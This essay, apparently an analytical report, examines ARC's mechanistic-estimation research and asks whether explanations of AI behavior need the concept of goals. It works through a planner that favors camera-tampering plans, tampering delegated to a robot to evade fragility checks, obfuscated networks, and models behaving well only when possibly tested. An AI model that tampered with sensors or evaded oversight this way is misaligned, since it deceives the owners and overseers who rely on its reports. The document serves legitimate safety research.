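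This method also applies to lookup tables. If a network has memorized unrelated facts and no account of them takes fewer bits than listing them, the list is a good enough explanation. If the network computes its answers by a general method, an account of the method should take fewer bits than the list. The same should apply to goals, although ARC doesn't put it this way. A part of an explanation that functions as a goal is worth including if it saves more bits than it takes to describe, whether or not anyone calls it a goal.

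### An explanation that finds a glider

The Alignment Research Center's *Finding gliders in the game of life* applies the same reasoning to an object that the explanation's users cannot describe. The game of life is an infinite grid of cells, each alive or dead. At every step, a live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbors are alive, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are. A glider is a pattern of five live cells that reappears one cell further along a diagonal every four steps in empty space.

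Imagine scientists who know none of this. They have two sensors, A and B, which lie 25 cells apart on a diagonal and report whether their cells are alive. Each sensor fires on 0.1 percent of steps. If they were independent, B would fire exactly 100 steps after A about 0.0001 percent of the time, but the scientists see this 100 times as often. They suspect something travels from A to B, and call it a "glider" without knowing what it is. They then train a model to predict the sensors. The model happens to work by filling a grid at random, with a tenth of the cells alive, and running the rules.

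The simplest heuristic argument treats every cell as independent at every step. It puts the share of live cells at 10 percent, then 5 percent, then about 0.75 percent, and it predicts no connection between the sensors. A better argument follows a chain of events. At any given cell, the random grid has about a 0.004 percent chance of containing the five cells of a glider. The space ahead of the glider will probably be empty. If it starts in the right place, the rules carry it through A and, 100 steps later, through B. The predicted rate rises to about 0.004 percent, which is 40 times the rate for independent sensors and a little under half the rate the scientists see.

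This argument refers only to cells and rules, not to any object. Yet the scientists can use it to test a new case by checking whether the five cells appeared and whether the path stayed clear. If both happened, they attribute the signal to a glider. Otherwise, they attribute it to coincidence or another mechanism. ARC wants to automate this test.

The test has a weakness that matters for the diamond in the vault. In the argument, gliders form by chance in the starting grid. But patterns called glider guns produce gliders one after another, and the test would flag a glider from a gun as an anomaly. Scientists who wanted to detect gliders would detect only those with the usual origin. ARC suggests looking for the latest common cause of both signals, which would be the glider rather than the event that made it, but is not sure this will work. The person who wrote the argument also already knew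 what a glider was, so the example shows that one can state the explanation without using the concept, but leaves open whether an algorithm could find it.

### Matching the accuracy of sampling

ARC writes an estimator as G(*X* | π), the best guess about a quantity *X* given an argument π, where π is an explanation and not a policy. For the circuit, let *X* be the share of inputs that give TRUE. With no argument, the estimate is 0.5. It rises to 0.75 when π includes the last gate, to about 0.78 when π also includes the NOT gates, and to 1 when π includes the full pattern.

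For years, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) lacked a standard for how good such estimates should be. Its paper *Competing with sampling* proposes random sampling, the method almost everyone uses now, as that standard. To estimate a network's average output, one runs it on *N* random inputs and averages the results. The expected squared error is the variance of the output divided by *N*. Sampling works well for common events and badly for rare ones. Suppose an alarm goes off only if a model's output meets three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. Seeing the alarm once would take about 10¹⁸ runs. Someone who knows from the model's structure that the conditions are independent can estimate each probability separately, with about three million runs in total, and multiply the results.

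The Matching Sampling Principle is ARC's conjecture that a mechanistic estimator can always do at least as well as sampling if it has the right explanation. Let *M* be a network with weights θ that takes a context *c* and an input *x*, and let ε set the tolerance for error. For every θ there should be an explanation π, not much longer than θ, such that

E_c[(G(θ, π, *c*, ε) − E_x[*M*(*c*, *x*)])²] ≤ ε² · E_c[Var_x *M*(*c*, *x*)].

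The right-hand side is the error one would expect from 1/ε² samples, and G may take no more time than running the network that many times, up to a constant factor. Without the context, π could state the network's average output and G could copy it. A random context creates too many possible questions for a short π to list all the answers.

G must also be mechanistic, a term for which ARC has no formal definition. The working rule is that G must never assume that unseen cases resemble the ones already seen. Suppose an uninformative argument puts a network's average output at 0, and G then runs the network on 100 of its 2ⁿ possible inputs and gets 1 each time. Someone relying on samples would conclude that the average is about 1. A mechanistic estimator must answer 100/2ⁿ, because nothing in its explanation connects the inputs it checked with the others. If the network really does always output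 1, ARC expects a short reason for this to exist, and G may answer 1 once π contains that reason. The rule matters because a model might behave well only when it might be under test, so the owner of the vault should not extrapolate from its good behavior on 100 inputs.

To illustrate why an explanation should always be able to do as well as sampling, ARC imagines a circuit that outputs 1 on 49 percent of its inputs when a simple argument predicts 50 percent. If the gap is too large to be chance, something causes it. Perhaps different gates reuse the same inputs, and π can include that fact. Or perhaps only the first ten input bits matter and, by chance, slightly fewer than half of their 1,024 combinations give 1. Then π only needs to specify which bits matter, and G can use its running time to check the combinations. In cases like this the estimator may do only slightly better than sampling.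 ARC hopes for a much larger advantage on trained networks, which have more structure.

By 2026, ARC was writing the estimator as G_m(*X* | π), where *m* is the amount of computation it may use. ARC used to worry about how an explanation should divide its limited space between important and trivial facts. Now π is supposed to describe the structure of the whole model once, and G_m uses more computation to work out the unimportant details. For a network with a trillion parameters, ARC hopes that an explanation of about the same size will help answer any typical question, such as how much less often a chess model wins after losing its queen. G_m should estimate this more accurately than playing out games would with the same amount of computation.

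### Following a distribution through a network

ARC's most developed estimator, cumulant propagation, describes how a network's internal numbers vary over all possible inputs. It updates this description one layer at a time, without running the network on any particular input.

Cumulants are the statistics in the description. First-order cumulants are averages, and second-order cumulants are variances and covariances. Those of third order and above measure how far a distribution departs from a Gaussian, or bell-shaped, one, for which they are all zero. A layer's weighted sums are easy to handle, since the average of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the averages, and similar rules hold for higher orders. The fixed function that follows is harder. If its input *z* is Gaussian with mean μ and standard deviation *s*, and the function replaces negative values with zero, the average output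 is

E[max(*z*, 0)] = μ · Φ(μ/*s*) + *s* · φ(μ/*s*),

where φ is the standard bell curve and Φ(*t*) is the share of it that lies below *t*. When *z* is not quite Gaussian, the method adds corrections that depend on the higher cumulants. Tracking more of them costs more computation and usually gives a better answer.

In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) tested this on multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), plain networks in which every unit in a layer feeds every unit in the next. They gave each network random weights and estimated its average output on Gaussian inputs. Tracking cumulants up to order *K* in a network with *n* units per layer gives a squared error proportional to 1/*n*ᴷ. For a fixed number of layers and a small enough error, they prove that the best version of their method needs about *n* times less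 computation than sampling. The proof covers polynomial activation functions, and they expect it to extend to others.

In experiments with 256 units per layer, the best versions of the method beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000 with two hidden layers and by 10 to 100 with four. With eight hidden layers, they began to do worse than sampling once the method tracked fourth-order cumulants. The results for rare events are the most relevant to safety. With a computing budget of about 5,700 samples, sampling gives almost no information about events much rarer than 1 in 5,700. The mechanistic estimate stayed within 30 percent for events 100 times rarer than that.

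### A search that favors tampering

The following example is this report's own, and numerical integration confirms its figures. A planner like the one in the SmartVault scores 1,000 plans and carries out the highest-scoring one. Of these, 990 are honest, and their scores follow a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The other ten tamper with the cameras. Their scores have the same spread but a mean of 2, because staged video tends to look better than real video. All the scores are independent. How often does the planner pick a tampering plan?

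An argument that has noticed no difference between the plans gives each an equal chance of winning, so the answer is 1 percent. Now add the difference in scores. All 990 honest plans score below *t* with probability Φ(*t*)⁹⁹⁰, and all ten tampering plans score below *t* with probability Φ(*t* − 2)¹⁰. The best tampering score therefore has the density

f_T(*t*) = 10 · φ(*t* − 2) · Φ(*t* − 2)⁹,

and the chance that it beats every honest plan is

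∫ f_T(*t*) · Φ(*t*)⁹⁹⁰ d*t* ≈ 0.67.

The planner tampers about two times in three, although tampering plans make up 1 percent of the total.

The size of the search also matters. With 99 honest plans and one that tampers, the proportion is the same, but the chance that a tampering plan scores highest drops to about 0.32. The best of 99 honest scores averages 2.50, while a single tampering plan averages 2. In the larger search, the best honest score averages 3.24 and the best tampering score 3.54. So a planner that is fairly safe when it considers 100 plans can become dangerous when it considers more plans in the same proportion.

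Like any heuristic argument, this one can turn out wrong when someone notices further structure. Suppose the ten tampering plans are slight variations on one trick and always receive the same score. Tampering then has one chance at a high score instead of ten, and the probability of tampering in the search over 1,000 plans falls from 0.67 to about 0.12. Someone who notices this should revise the estimate, and the revision also concerns only the scores.

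The derivation uses scores, a maximum and independence, but no concept of wanting. The same integral would give the chance that the heaviest of 1,000 hailstones fell from a particular cloud, even though hailstones have no goals. A defender of premise 2 can fairly reply that a maximum is already a concept of optimization. But any programmer can define a maximum in one line, so it provides very little support for premise 3.

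An estimator also doesn't have to identify the maximum as the end of a search. The larger of two numbers *a* and *b* is *b* + max(*a* − *b*, 0), which requires only weighted sums and max(*x*, 0), a function that many networks use in every layer. Ten rounds of pairwise comparison are enough to find the highest score among 1,000 plans. In principle, cumulant propagation could follow the scores through these comparisons as it follows any other numbers. Even the first two cumulants, the mean and variance, give nearly the right answer here. If the best honest score and the best tampering score are both treated as Gaussian, the estimated chance of tampering is again about 0.67.

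However, the example assumes a lot. Someone has already located the search and knows which of the network's internal numbers are scores and which plan each one belongs to. In a trained network, finding this out could be most of the work. The score distributions are also assumed to be known. The gap of 2 between their means accounts for most of the result, and a real explanation would have to derive that gap from how the network rates predicted videos. Finally, someone has labeled ten of the plans as tampering, but the integral doesn't cover who decides that or how.

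### How far the methods reach in 2026

All of the Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) strongest results are about random objects. Besides the work on random MLPs, *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* describes estimators for problems such as how often a random logical formula is true. A random network has no learned search to explain. Its internal values are nearly Gaussian because each sums many weakly related terms, and training can destroy this property. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares its result to the base case of a proof by induction. The missing inductive step is a rule for updating the explanation each time training changes the weights. ARC suspects that the explanation will have to specify which higher-order cumulants have become important, because there are far too many for the estimator to track them all.

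ARC's results on trained networks are much more limited. It reported substantial progress, but not a full solution, on networks with one very wide hidden layer in which only the last set of weights is trained. Wu and colleagues also used their estimator in place of samples to train a small network to imitate a random one. This worked, though slightly less efficiently than ordinary training, perhaps because the guarantees no longer hold once the weights stop being random. None of this work covers a trained network that plans.

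The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has asked outsiders for help even with the base case. Its *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* says that good estimators for trained networks are hard to design "even for tiny models" and that ARC's methods for random networks break down as the networks get deeper. The contest began with random networks of eight hidden layers and allows any method, including sampling. AIcrowd, which runs it with ARC, set a $100,000 prize pool and scheduled the results for October 1, 2026. ARC strongly expects the best possible algorithm to avoid sampling entirely. But some contestants reported that sampling methods led the first phase on the raw score, and one found that cumulant propagation lost to sampling in networks 32 layers deep. The public write-ups may not represent the field, though. According to *A technique census of Phase 1*, a survey posted on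 the contest's forum, one entrant checked 1,405 graded submissions and found that 864 had beaten his own, nearly all without a public description.

These results support only the conclusion that, for some networks, one can predict behavior from the weights better than by watching the network run, using only statistical terms. It is still a conjecture that the same is true of a network that has learned to search.

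### Finding the explanation

An explanation may exist but be too hard to find. The Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* calls this the most likely way for the plan to fail, but also gives a reason for optimism. Once researchers have a formal definition of an explanation and a way to check one, finding explanations becomes a well-posed search problem. A computer can score candidates and improve them step by step, much as gradient descent improves a network. That would be an advance over the many AI alignment problems that still lack a precise definition of a solution, although critics suspect that this approach only moves the difficulty elsewhere.

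Such a search might be feasible because an explanation with no more parameters than the network should take about as much effort to find as the network took to train. ARC points out that this can't be quite right. The rules of the game of life fit into perhaps 200 bits, but an explanation of some regularity in the game might depend on a pattern of 250 cells. Gliders illustrate a possible way around this problem. They cause a noticeable correlation only because they keep appearing in random grids, so a program that searches random grids for as long as the model simulates them should find gliders too. ARC concludes that finding an explanation plausibly takes no more effort than finding and running the model, but says it has neither a strong argument for this in the worst case nor a convincing counterexample.

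Obfuscation makes the worst case look bleak if the search for an explanation begins only after training. If someone scrambled the planner above as thoroughly as most cryptographers think possible, it would choose the same plans and tamper just as often, but no efficient inspection would uncover the scores. A short explanation would still exist, consisting of the original program and a description of the scrambling, but nobody could recover it from the scrambled code in a reasonable time.

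The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wants methods that would work even against a network that resists inspection, though it doesn't claim that gradient descent scrambles networks like this. It therefore considers it necessary to monitor training. A second algorithm would run alongside the one that trains the network, receive the same random starting weights and training examples, and build the explanation from them. ARC's formal version, "train and explain", requires that every training algorithm have an explaining algorithm that takes as long, up to a constant factor. If the two took equally long, safety would double the compute needed for training, which ARC considers a small sacrifice for avoiding a catastrophe.

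Watching the training may also reveal facts that are hard to confirm from the finished network. Suppose that a training algorithm tries many random networks and keeps the one whose average output happens to be furthest from what its structure would suggest. Someone who watched the process knows that the network's average is unusual in this way. Someone who has only the weights can't verify this without a great deal of work, so the estimator has to rely on the explanation without checking it. ARC accepts this for "train and explain" because it requires accuracy only on average over the randomness of training. But this weakens the earlier case for optimism, which relied on being able to check explanations.

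ARC thinks the record of training could consist of short programs. AlphaZero, which learned board games by playing against itself, is an example. In principle, a short program containing the rules of the games and the learning algorithm, together with the random numbers used in training, is enough to reproduce the whole network. Running that program would take as long as the original training, so ARC imagines supplementing it with longer programs that run faster. ARC says it doesn't yet fully understand a single nontrivial problem of this kind. This approach would also bring the history of training back into the explanation, and under Christiano's 2022 distinction, an appeal to that history is teleological.

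## Arguments that an explanation cannot do without goals

An integral over scores was enough to explain how often a toy planner tampers with its cameras. A defender of premise 2 can answer that the example was too easy, because it covered one decision inside one machine and someone had already found the scores. There are four arguments that explaining harder cases requires goals. The first is based on patterns that a particle-by-particle account misses, and the second on how easy it is to predict who will win a game of chess. The third concerns the people and machines that a model acts through, and the fourth the training that produced it.

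### What the Martians miss

In *True Believers*, Dennett imagines Martians so intelligent that they can predict everything people do from physics alone, without thinking of anyone as believing or wanting anything. When a stockbroker orders 500 shares of General Motors, they can predict exactly how his fingers will move as he dials and how his vocal cords will vibrate. But the market would have gone on in the same way if he had dialed with another finger or worded the order differently, or if another broker had placed it. Dennett says that Martians who don't see this have missed a real pattern, however good their predictions are.

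Write *M* for the exact movements, *O* for the fact that someone has placed the order, and *Y* for what the market does next. The pattern is that

P(*Y* | *O*, *M*) = P(*Y* | *O*).

This has the same form as Christiano's claim that the weights screen off the training history. The Martians can calculate *Y* from any *M*, but they haven't noticed that *M* affects *Y* only through *O*.

Dennett also has a Martian compete with a human at prediction. Both overhear a woman's side of a telephone call. She learns that her husband is bringing his boss home within the hour, and she asks him to buy wine on the way. The human predicts that a car will soon stop outside and two people will get out, one carrying a bottle. The Martian reaches the same prediction only after an enormous calculation. The human's success would look like magic to a Martian who had no idea of beliefs and desires.

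Hilary Putnam had used a simpler example in *Philosophy and Our Mental Life* (1975). A board has a round hole one inch across and a square hole one inch on each side. A square peg that measures fifteen-sixteenths of an inch on each side goes through the square hole but not the round one. Geometry explains this better than a derivation from the positions of the peg's atoms would. The peg's diagonal is about 1.33 inches, too long for a one-inch circle, and the same is true of any rigid square peg of that size, whatever its material.

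Applied to premise 2, the argument runs as follows.

1. A good explanation of a behavior shows which changes of detail would have made no difference to it.
2. When a system pursues a goal, the interchangeable details have nothing in common except the goal they serve.

Therefore, a good explanation of such a system's behavior has to mention the goal.

Putnam's peg example supports the first of these premises but not the second, because the list of atoms leaves out the peg's size and shape, and the peg has no goals.

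One might object that only a limited observer needs such patterns, and that ARC isn't writing for limited observers. Its explanations may be as large as the network, and humans need not be able to read them. In the discussion below *Returning to ARC*, ARC's side said that it never expects to leave out fine detail for simplicity, and that it plans to handle larger models by using more computation.

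But the Martians have unlimited computing power, and ARC's estimator does not. Suppose the broker's order can vary in 40 ways that make no difference, with two options for each. That gives 2⁴⁰ versions, about a trillion. An estimator that treated each version as a separate case would do far worse than sampling, because a few hundred sampled orders would show that the market responds in much the same way to each. To compete with sampling, the estimator has to handle all the versions together, so its explanation must contain something like *O*. ARC's side makes a similar distinction. It wants to capture all the structure a model has learned, but says the behavior also contains an exponential amount of unstructured detail. An estimator can work out more of that detail only by spending more computation.

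The objection fails, but that does not establish the argument's second premise. The estimator needs a variable that makes other details irrelevant, and in a neural network such a variable can be a list of internal numbers. If two chess positions look very different but lead the network to give the same moves the same scores, it will make the same choice in both. A computer could in principle find these scores by checking whether anything else still affects the choice once they are fixed, without using the fact that they measure progress toward a win.

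Dennett has a better case when the pattern covers many different systems. A human grandmaster, a hand-written engine and a trained network may all take an undefended rook, even if nothing inside them matches. Saying that they all want to win may then be the only short description of what they share. This is why Dennett lets a different broker place the order in his example. ARC, however, explains one network at a time, from that network's weights, and its explanations of two networks could have nothing in common.

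### Knowing who will win

An amateur who plays against Stockfish, one of the strongest chess engines, can't predict its moves. If she could, she could play them herself. But she can confidently predict that she will lose. She doesn't know the engine's code, and reading it wouldn't help her. She bases her prediction on knowing that the engine plays to win and is good at it.

The argument from this to premise 2 has two steps. First, she can predict the outcome without knowing the moves, so an account of the moves alone can't explain the outcome. Second, only the goal the engine pursues in every game connects so many different games to the same outcome.

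Chess ratings already cast some doubt on the second step. If one player's rating is *D* points higher than the other's, the standard formula gives her expected score per game, with a draw counting as half, as

1 / (1 + 10^(−*D*/400)).

In the Elo rating system, a lead of 400 points gives an expected score of about 0.91. The formula uses only ratings, which summarize past results, and takes no account of moves or goals. It works as long as the next game resembles earlier ones, but it goes wrong when a player decides to lose on purpose. Someone who knows what the player wants can therefore better judge when the rating will mislead. But that judgment depends on the player continuing to want the same thing in new conditions, and safety researchers doubt that this holds for a trained network. Settling the doubt requires explaining why predictions based on the goal work when they do.

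There is also an ordinary statistical reason why outcomes can be easier to predict than moves. Suppose that a game lasts 60 moves and that each move changes the stronger player's advantage by an independent, bell-shaped random amount with mean 0.3 and standard deviation 1. A single move improves her position only 62 percent of the time. After 60 moves her total advantage has a mean of 18 and a standard deviation of √60, or about 7.7, so she is ahead with probability

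Φ(18/7.7) ≈ 0.99.

A casino can forecast its yearly profit from roulette without being able to forecast the next spin, even though a roulette wheel has no goals. Being able to predict a system's overall result but not its individual steps therefore doesn't show that the system has goals.

A defender of the argument can ask where the 0.3 comes from, and why it stays positive in openings that are new to the engine. Saying that the engine is trying to win explains this for every opening. An estimator would have to derive the number from the network's computation, and repeat the derivation for every kind of position unless it found what the positions share. As with the broker, the estimator would need an intermediate variable that influences the choice of move in all of them, perhaps the network's own estimate of its chance of winning. The statistics alone don't remove the need for something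 that plays the role of a goal.

ARC's 2026 reply to Matolcsi puts a figure on its example of the chess model that loses its queen, which might become 96.2 percent less likely to beat a particular opponent. The figure is an illustration, and ARC does not claim to have derived it. But a little arithmetic shows how much ARC asks of an estimator that has to do better than playing out games. If the model otherwise wins half its games, a 96.2 percent reduction leaves it winning 1.9 percent of them. Even if one already knew the first rate exactly, measuring the reduction with a standard error of 0.05 percentage points would take

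0.019 × 0.981 / 0.00025² ≈ 300,000 games.

The estimator would have to reach that accuracy with less computation than 300,000 games require.

In 2025, ARC still expected to accept some facts without explaining them, such as the rule that a queen is worth nine pawns. That was worrying, because someone who accepts the value of a queen as a brute fact has no obvious reason not to accept "the model tells the truth" in the same way. ARC now intends to explain everything in a system that consists purely of computation. By that standard, an explanation could not stop at "the engine is trying to win" either.

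According to the discussion below *Returning to ARC*, predicting which of two chess programs will win requires an explanation of both. If the programs are neural networks, ARC hopes that gradient descent will learn the explanations. If a person wrote one of the programs by hand, a person may also have to write part of its explanation, and ARC conjectures that this is not much harder than designing the program. An explanation of a network should identify what its good play depends on, so that one can find positions where that condition fails and the network plays badly. It should also show which changes would make the network less likely to play badly on purpose.

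None of this exists yet. ARC's side expects a chess network to be about as hard to explain as a language model, except that we know exactly where the chess network's inputs come from. It also said that ARC can't yet fully explain even the simplest trained networks, and that doing so for AlgZoo, its collection of tiny networks for algorithmic tasks, including one with 432 parameters, would be a huge milestone. If the conjecture about chess is true, the argument's second step fails, because a mechanism would also connect the many games with the one outcome. Otherwise, people may have no better way to predict a strong player than the amateur's.

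In either case, someone has to ask about winning. Nothing about an estimator that can answer any question about a chess network singles out checkmate over, for example, the number of times the bishops move. This is harmless in chess, where the rules define a win in a few lines, but the owner of the SmartVault has no such definition of a safe diamond.

### Shop staff, robots and successors

Matolcsi gives the example of a shop that will have food tomorrow because its staff are competent. This example concerns what happens outside the model. ARC recommends his posts to readers who want to understand the objections to its research.

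1. An AI system will bring about many of its effects through people, companies and other machines.
2. Nobody can concisely explain what these do without mentioning what they want and that they are good at getting it.
3. An explanation of the AI's effects has to include an explanation of what they do.

Therefore, an explanation of what an AI brings about has to contain steps that cite goals.

Christiano's point about screening off covers only the model's outputs, so it doesn't address this argument. Whether a diamond stays in its vault also depends on how guards, thieves and suppliers respond to those outputs, and the weights don't determine their responses.

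The conclusion would be easier to accept if explanations that cite goals were safe to rely on. But as Matolcsi warned, "the AI is competent and wants the picture" fits honest guarding and tampering alike. Suppose that such an AI succeeds 99 percent of the time whichever method it uses. By Bayes' theorem,

P(tampering | picture) / P(honest | picture) = (0.99 / 0.99) × P(tampering) / P(honest),

so someone who sees the diamond on camera should leave the odds of tampering exactly where they were. ARC's older plan for eliciting latent knowledge included a step that this kind of explanation can't support. In *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?*, the Alignment Research Center lists, among the plan's three major challenges, checking whether a particular instance of a behavior happens "because of" a particular explanation. If the explanation is only that the AI is competent and wants the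 picture, both the honest instance and the dishonest one pass the check.

ARC would therefore have to allow goals when it explains the shop but restrict them when it explains the AI. Matolcsi says it was never clear to him where to draw the line. An AI that guards a vault might hire people or design a second AI to do part of the job. "The guards are competent and will do what we pay them for" sounds like the sentence about the shop's staff. But if the AI pays the guards to keep the picture looking right, this sentence is as useless to the owner as the one about the AI.

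*David Matolcsi's Shortform* recounts how quickly Matolcsi's friends found this problem when he tried to explain ARC's work to them. ARC had hoped to detect tampering by its fragility, since deleting some of the actions from a tampering plan should make the faked image inconsistent. Faking a scene for several cameras, for example, takes several coordinated actions, and without one of them the views would no longer agree. His friends asked what would happen if the AI built a robot to tamper with the cameras. The AI's own plan would then contain little more than building the robot, and the robot would do the coordinating. ARC's answer was to delete parts of the heuristic argument instead of actions, and to construct heuristic arguments so that they carry over when the AI delegates. When his friends asked what that meant, Matolcsi couldn't tell them. Someone who had discussed the details with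 him replied that the objection was less basic than he made it sound, and that judging whether it is fatal would require digging into those details.

While he was at ARC, the usual answer to such worries was that an explanation must include the facts about guards or robots that the model uses, and can leave out the rest. If the AI builds the robot in order to tamper, that plan is somewhere in its computation, so the explanation has to include it. The explanation can leave out what the robot does if the AI could not have predicted it.

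Matolcsi suspects that this answer changes what ARC is explaining. An AI that solves programming problems succeeds partly because its Python interpreter runs code correctly. An explanation limited to the AI's beliefs about the interpreter would show why the AI expects to succeed, but ARC wants to know why it does succeed. In its 2026 reply, ARC agrees about the aim and says the explanation will have to include facts about the world, such as that a calculator gives accurate answers. A learning algorithm would pick up these facts from data and represent them as flexibly as neural networks do. It would look for whatever helps predict the AI's performance on its task, which ARC thinks would cover at least everything the AI could have learned about its environment.

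In the shop example, the sentence about competent staff could become a learned regularity that connects orders with full shelves, without anyone having to define "competent" or "want". But the AI may also be able to predict what the staff would do if the shop stopped paying them, and a learned description that covered this might well represent what they want. Matolcsi would then be right that goals appear in the explanation, but they would appear inside a trained predictor, as people's goals are represented in a language model today. Gradient descent needs no formal theory of agency to produce such a predictor, so his conclusion can be true without supporting premise 3.

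A second difficulty, harder to set aside, arises when the model's environment contains other agents. Mike Winer's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* explains why the Alignment Research Center (ARC) is willing to learn about the world from samples but not about a model. Gradient descent has optimized the model's parameters to look good to people, and quite possibly to fool them, but nothing has optimized nature's parameters for that. This seems right about weather and calculators. It is less clearly right about hired guards, who may have their own reasons to look honest, and it is wrong about a second AI that the model has trained to produce good pictures. An explanation that treats this second AI as part of the environment and describes it by its past behavior assumes that it will behave the same way in unseen cases, which is the assumption ARC's methods are meant to avoid.

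In its 2026 reply, ARC says that its plan is meant for AI systems in the current paradigm and can't guarantee anything about all the systems that come after. If an AI builds another AI to do its job, neither people nor the first AI will know whether the new one is aligned. Even a well-aligned AI might fail at aligning its successor, as it might fail at any other difficult task. ARC would try to help it as it tries to help human researchers, by developing good alignment techniques.

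This is a reasonable limit if the first AI doesn't know what its successor will do. A less innocent case lies between such ignorance and a plan to tamper. Suppose the AI considers several designs for a guard robot and picks the one with the best predicted pictures, without working out how each robot would obtain them. It might pick a robot that swaps the diamond for a replica. The AI never represented the tampering, so an explanation limited to what the AI knows won't mention it. But the explanation would include the rule the AI used to pick the robot, and someone who saw that the rule depended only on pictures would have good reason to reject the plan. To see this, she would need to know what the AI selects for, though she would not need to call it a goal.

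### Whether AlphaZero's training explains it

ARC's idea that a short program could describe the structure of a trained network such as AlphaZero seems to bring goals back from another direction. Winer, in his piece for the Alignment Research Center, hopes to make the idea precise with two measures from computer science. The Kolmogorov complexity K(*W*) of a network's weights *W* is the length of the shortest program that outputs them. Sophistication separates the structured part of this length from the random part. Roughly, one looks for a set *S* of networks in which *W* is a typical member, such that

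K(*W*) ≈ K(*S*) + log₂|*S*|.

The first term is the length of the shortest program that specifies the set, and the second is the number of bits needed to pick *W* out of that set. For a network with random weights, *S* can be the set of all networks of that size, so the first term is tiny. For AlphaZero, *S* could be the set of networks that the learning algorithm might produce from the rules, and the second term would cover the random numbers used in one run. AlphaZero is very strange compared with random networks but may be quite ordinary among the members of this *S*. Winer hopes this turns a hard case into an average one, where a mechanistic estimator is more likely to succeed.

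One can read ARC's suggestion as a return to the teleological explanations that Christiano set aside in 2022, though this interpretation is only partly right. Saying that a learning algorithm produced AlphaZero's structure by rewarding wins is like saying that selection produced the eye because it helped animals see.

It is right that the program contains an objective. AlphaZero's network outputs an estimate *v* of how a game will end and a probability *p* for each legal move. The learning algorithm compares *v* with the actual result *z*, which is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. It compares each *p* with the share *q* of its search that the program spent on that move, and it changes the weights to reduce

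(*z* − *v*)² − Σ *q* log *p*,

together with a small penalty on large weights. Anyone who explains AlphaZero by this program has mentioned winning, because *z* is in it. But *z* has an exact definition that takes one line of code. If this is how goals enter an explanation, premise 3 gets no help from it.

The reading is wrong about the role of history. In the earlier example, a random number generator happens to produce AlphaZero's weights without any training. A biologist's explanation by selection would not apply to this copy, because nothing selected it. The short program would still apply, since it describes a process that would produce these weights, whether or not anything ever ran it, and K(*W*) depends only on the weights. ARC's suggestion therefore passes Christiano's own 2022 test, that an explanation of the trained network must also hold for the random copy.

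Christiano's claim that the weights screen off the training history is true for an observer with unlimited computing power. ARC still wants to watch the training because a bounded estimator can make better guesses about a model's behavior when it has that history. Similarly, a computer can multiply two 300-digit primes almost instantly, but nobody knows how to recover the primes from the product in a reasonable time on an ordinary computer. The product determines its factors, so an observer with unlimited computing power would learn nothing by watching the multiplication, while anyone else would learn the factors. Someone who has seen the two primes, though, can explain why their product isn't prime without mentioning how she learned them.

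Christiano objected that two models can share a teleological explanation while working differently inside. This objection does not apply if the program includes the random numbers used in training, because the program then produces exactly one network.

Without those random numbers, the program describes every network that the same training might have produced, and the same complaint applies. Engineers who train many agents with the same rules and learning algorithm in mazes with red doors may find that some seek doors and others seek red things, depending on the random starting weights. The theory would then count as random the bits that specify which of these an agent seeks, which is what its owner most wants to know. Every run might instead learn the same thing, in which case the structured part would include it. The measure does not determine in advance which of these will happen.

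AlphaZero is also a favorable example because its program needs no outside data. A program that reproduced a language model would have to include its training text or describe where the text came from, and people wrote most of that text for their own purposes. Explaining that model by its origin would therefore raise the same problem as the shop staff. Winer calls this part of ARC's plan half-baked and says that continued failure to find good toy examples would be "a huge red flag".

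### Which requirement each argument supports

Researchers might need goals to state an explanation, to find it, or to use it in a safety decision. Dennett's Martian example is about the first of these. It shows that a usable explanation has to include variables that leave out irrelevant detail, and in a network that plans, one of those variables may play the role of a goal. This supports premise 2 only if playing that role is enough to make the variable a concept of a goal. The support is stronger for someone who wants a single statement about many different models, such as a regulator writing a rule against tampering, because the models' aims may be the simplest thing they have in common.

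The amateur's prediction about Stockfish is weak evidence about what an explanation must state, at least if ARC's conjecture about chess is true. It is better evidence that goals help people find and use explanations. People who think of a network as trying to win know which internal quantities to look for, and someone has to choose winning as the outcome to estimate before any estimator can help.

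Of the four arguments, Matolcsi's best supports premise 2 as a claim about stating an explanation, because it concerns people and machines whose workings no one will have written down. Even there, the goals might appear only as part of a learned description of the world. His example of the two ways to show a diamond on camera is a reason not to rely on goals in a safety decision unless the explanation also covers the means. AlphaZero's origin mainly supports premise 2 as a claim about finding an explanation. A description of the training may be the only practical way to find the structure of the weights, and the objective in that description is a number the programmers had already defined.

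## What has been found inside networks that plan

Since 2024, researchers have studied the internals of several networks that seem to plan. Their explanations are a practical test of premise 2, because a reader can check whether the words "goal" and "search" help explain what the networks do. The most complete explanation is of a small puzzle-solving network. The explanations of chess networks and language models cover much less of what those models do.

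### Reading a plan and changing it

A network's activations are the numbers its layers compute for a particular input. To look for a plan in them, researchers often train a probe, a small classifier that uses the activations to predict something about the network's later behavior. A linear probe has a list of weights *w_k* for each possible answer *k*. It multiplies each list by the activations *g* and picks the answer with the highest *w_k* · *g*. If its answers are usually right, the information is decodable from the activations.

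The network might still not use that information. It could work out its next three moves, act on them, and also leave a copy of them in a place that no later layer reads. A probe would find the copy, but erasing it would change nothing. To find out whether the network uses what a probe can read, researchers have to change the activations and watch the behavior. Let do(*g* = *g*′) mean that an experimenter sets the activations to *g*′. If *g*′ and *g*″ encode different plans, the network causally uses the plan for a behavior *B* when

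P(*B* | do(*g* = *g*′)) ≠ P(*B* | do(*g* = *g*″))

and the behavior changes in the way one would expect from the difference between the plans. An explanation that cites an unused copy may predict the network's ordinary behavior perfectly well, but it will fail as soon as something alters the copy.

### A network that solves Sokoban

In Sokoban, a player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small walled room. The player can't pull boxes, so a careless move can make the puzzle unsolvable. The network researchers have studied most is a Deep Repeating ConvLSTM, or DRC. It has three layers and runs through them three times before each move, carrying activations over from one move to the next. Each layer has 32 channels, and each channel is a grid with one number for every square of the board. The network learned from rewards alone, without a built-in search procedure or a model of the game,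 yet it solves more puzzles when it has extra time to compute before its first move.

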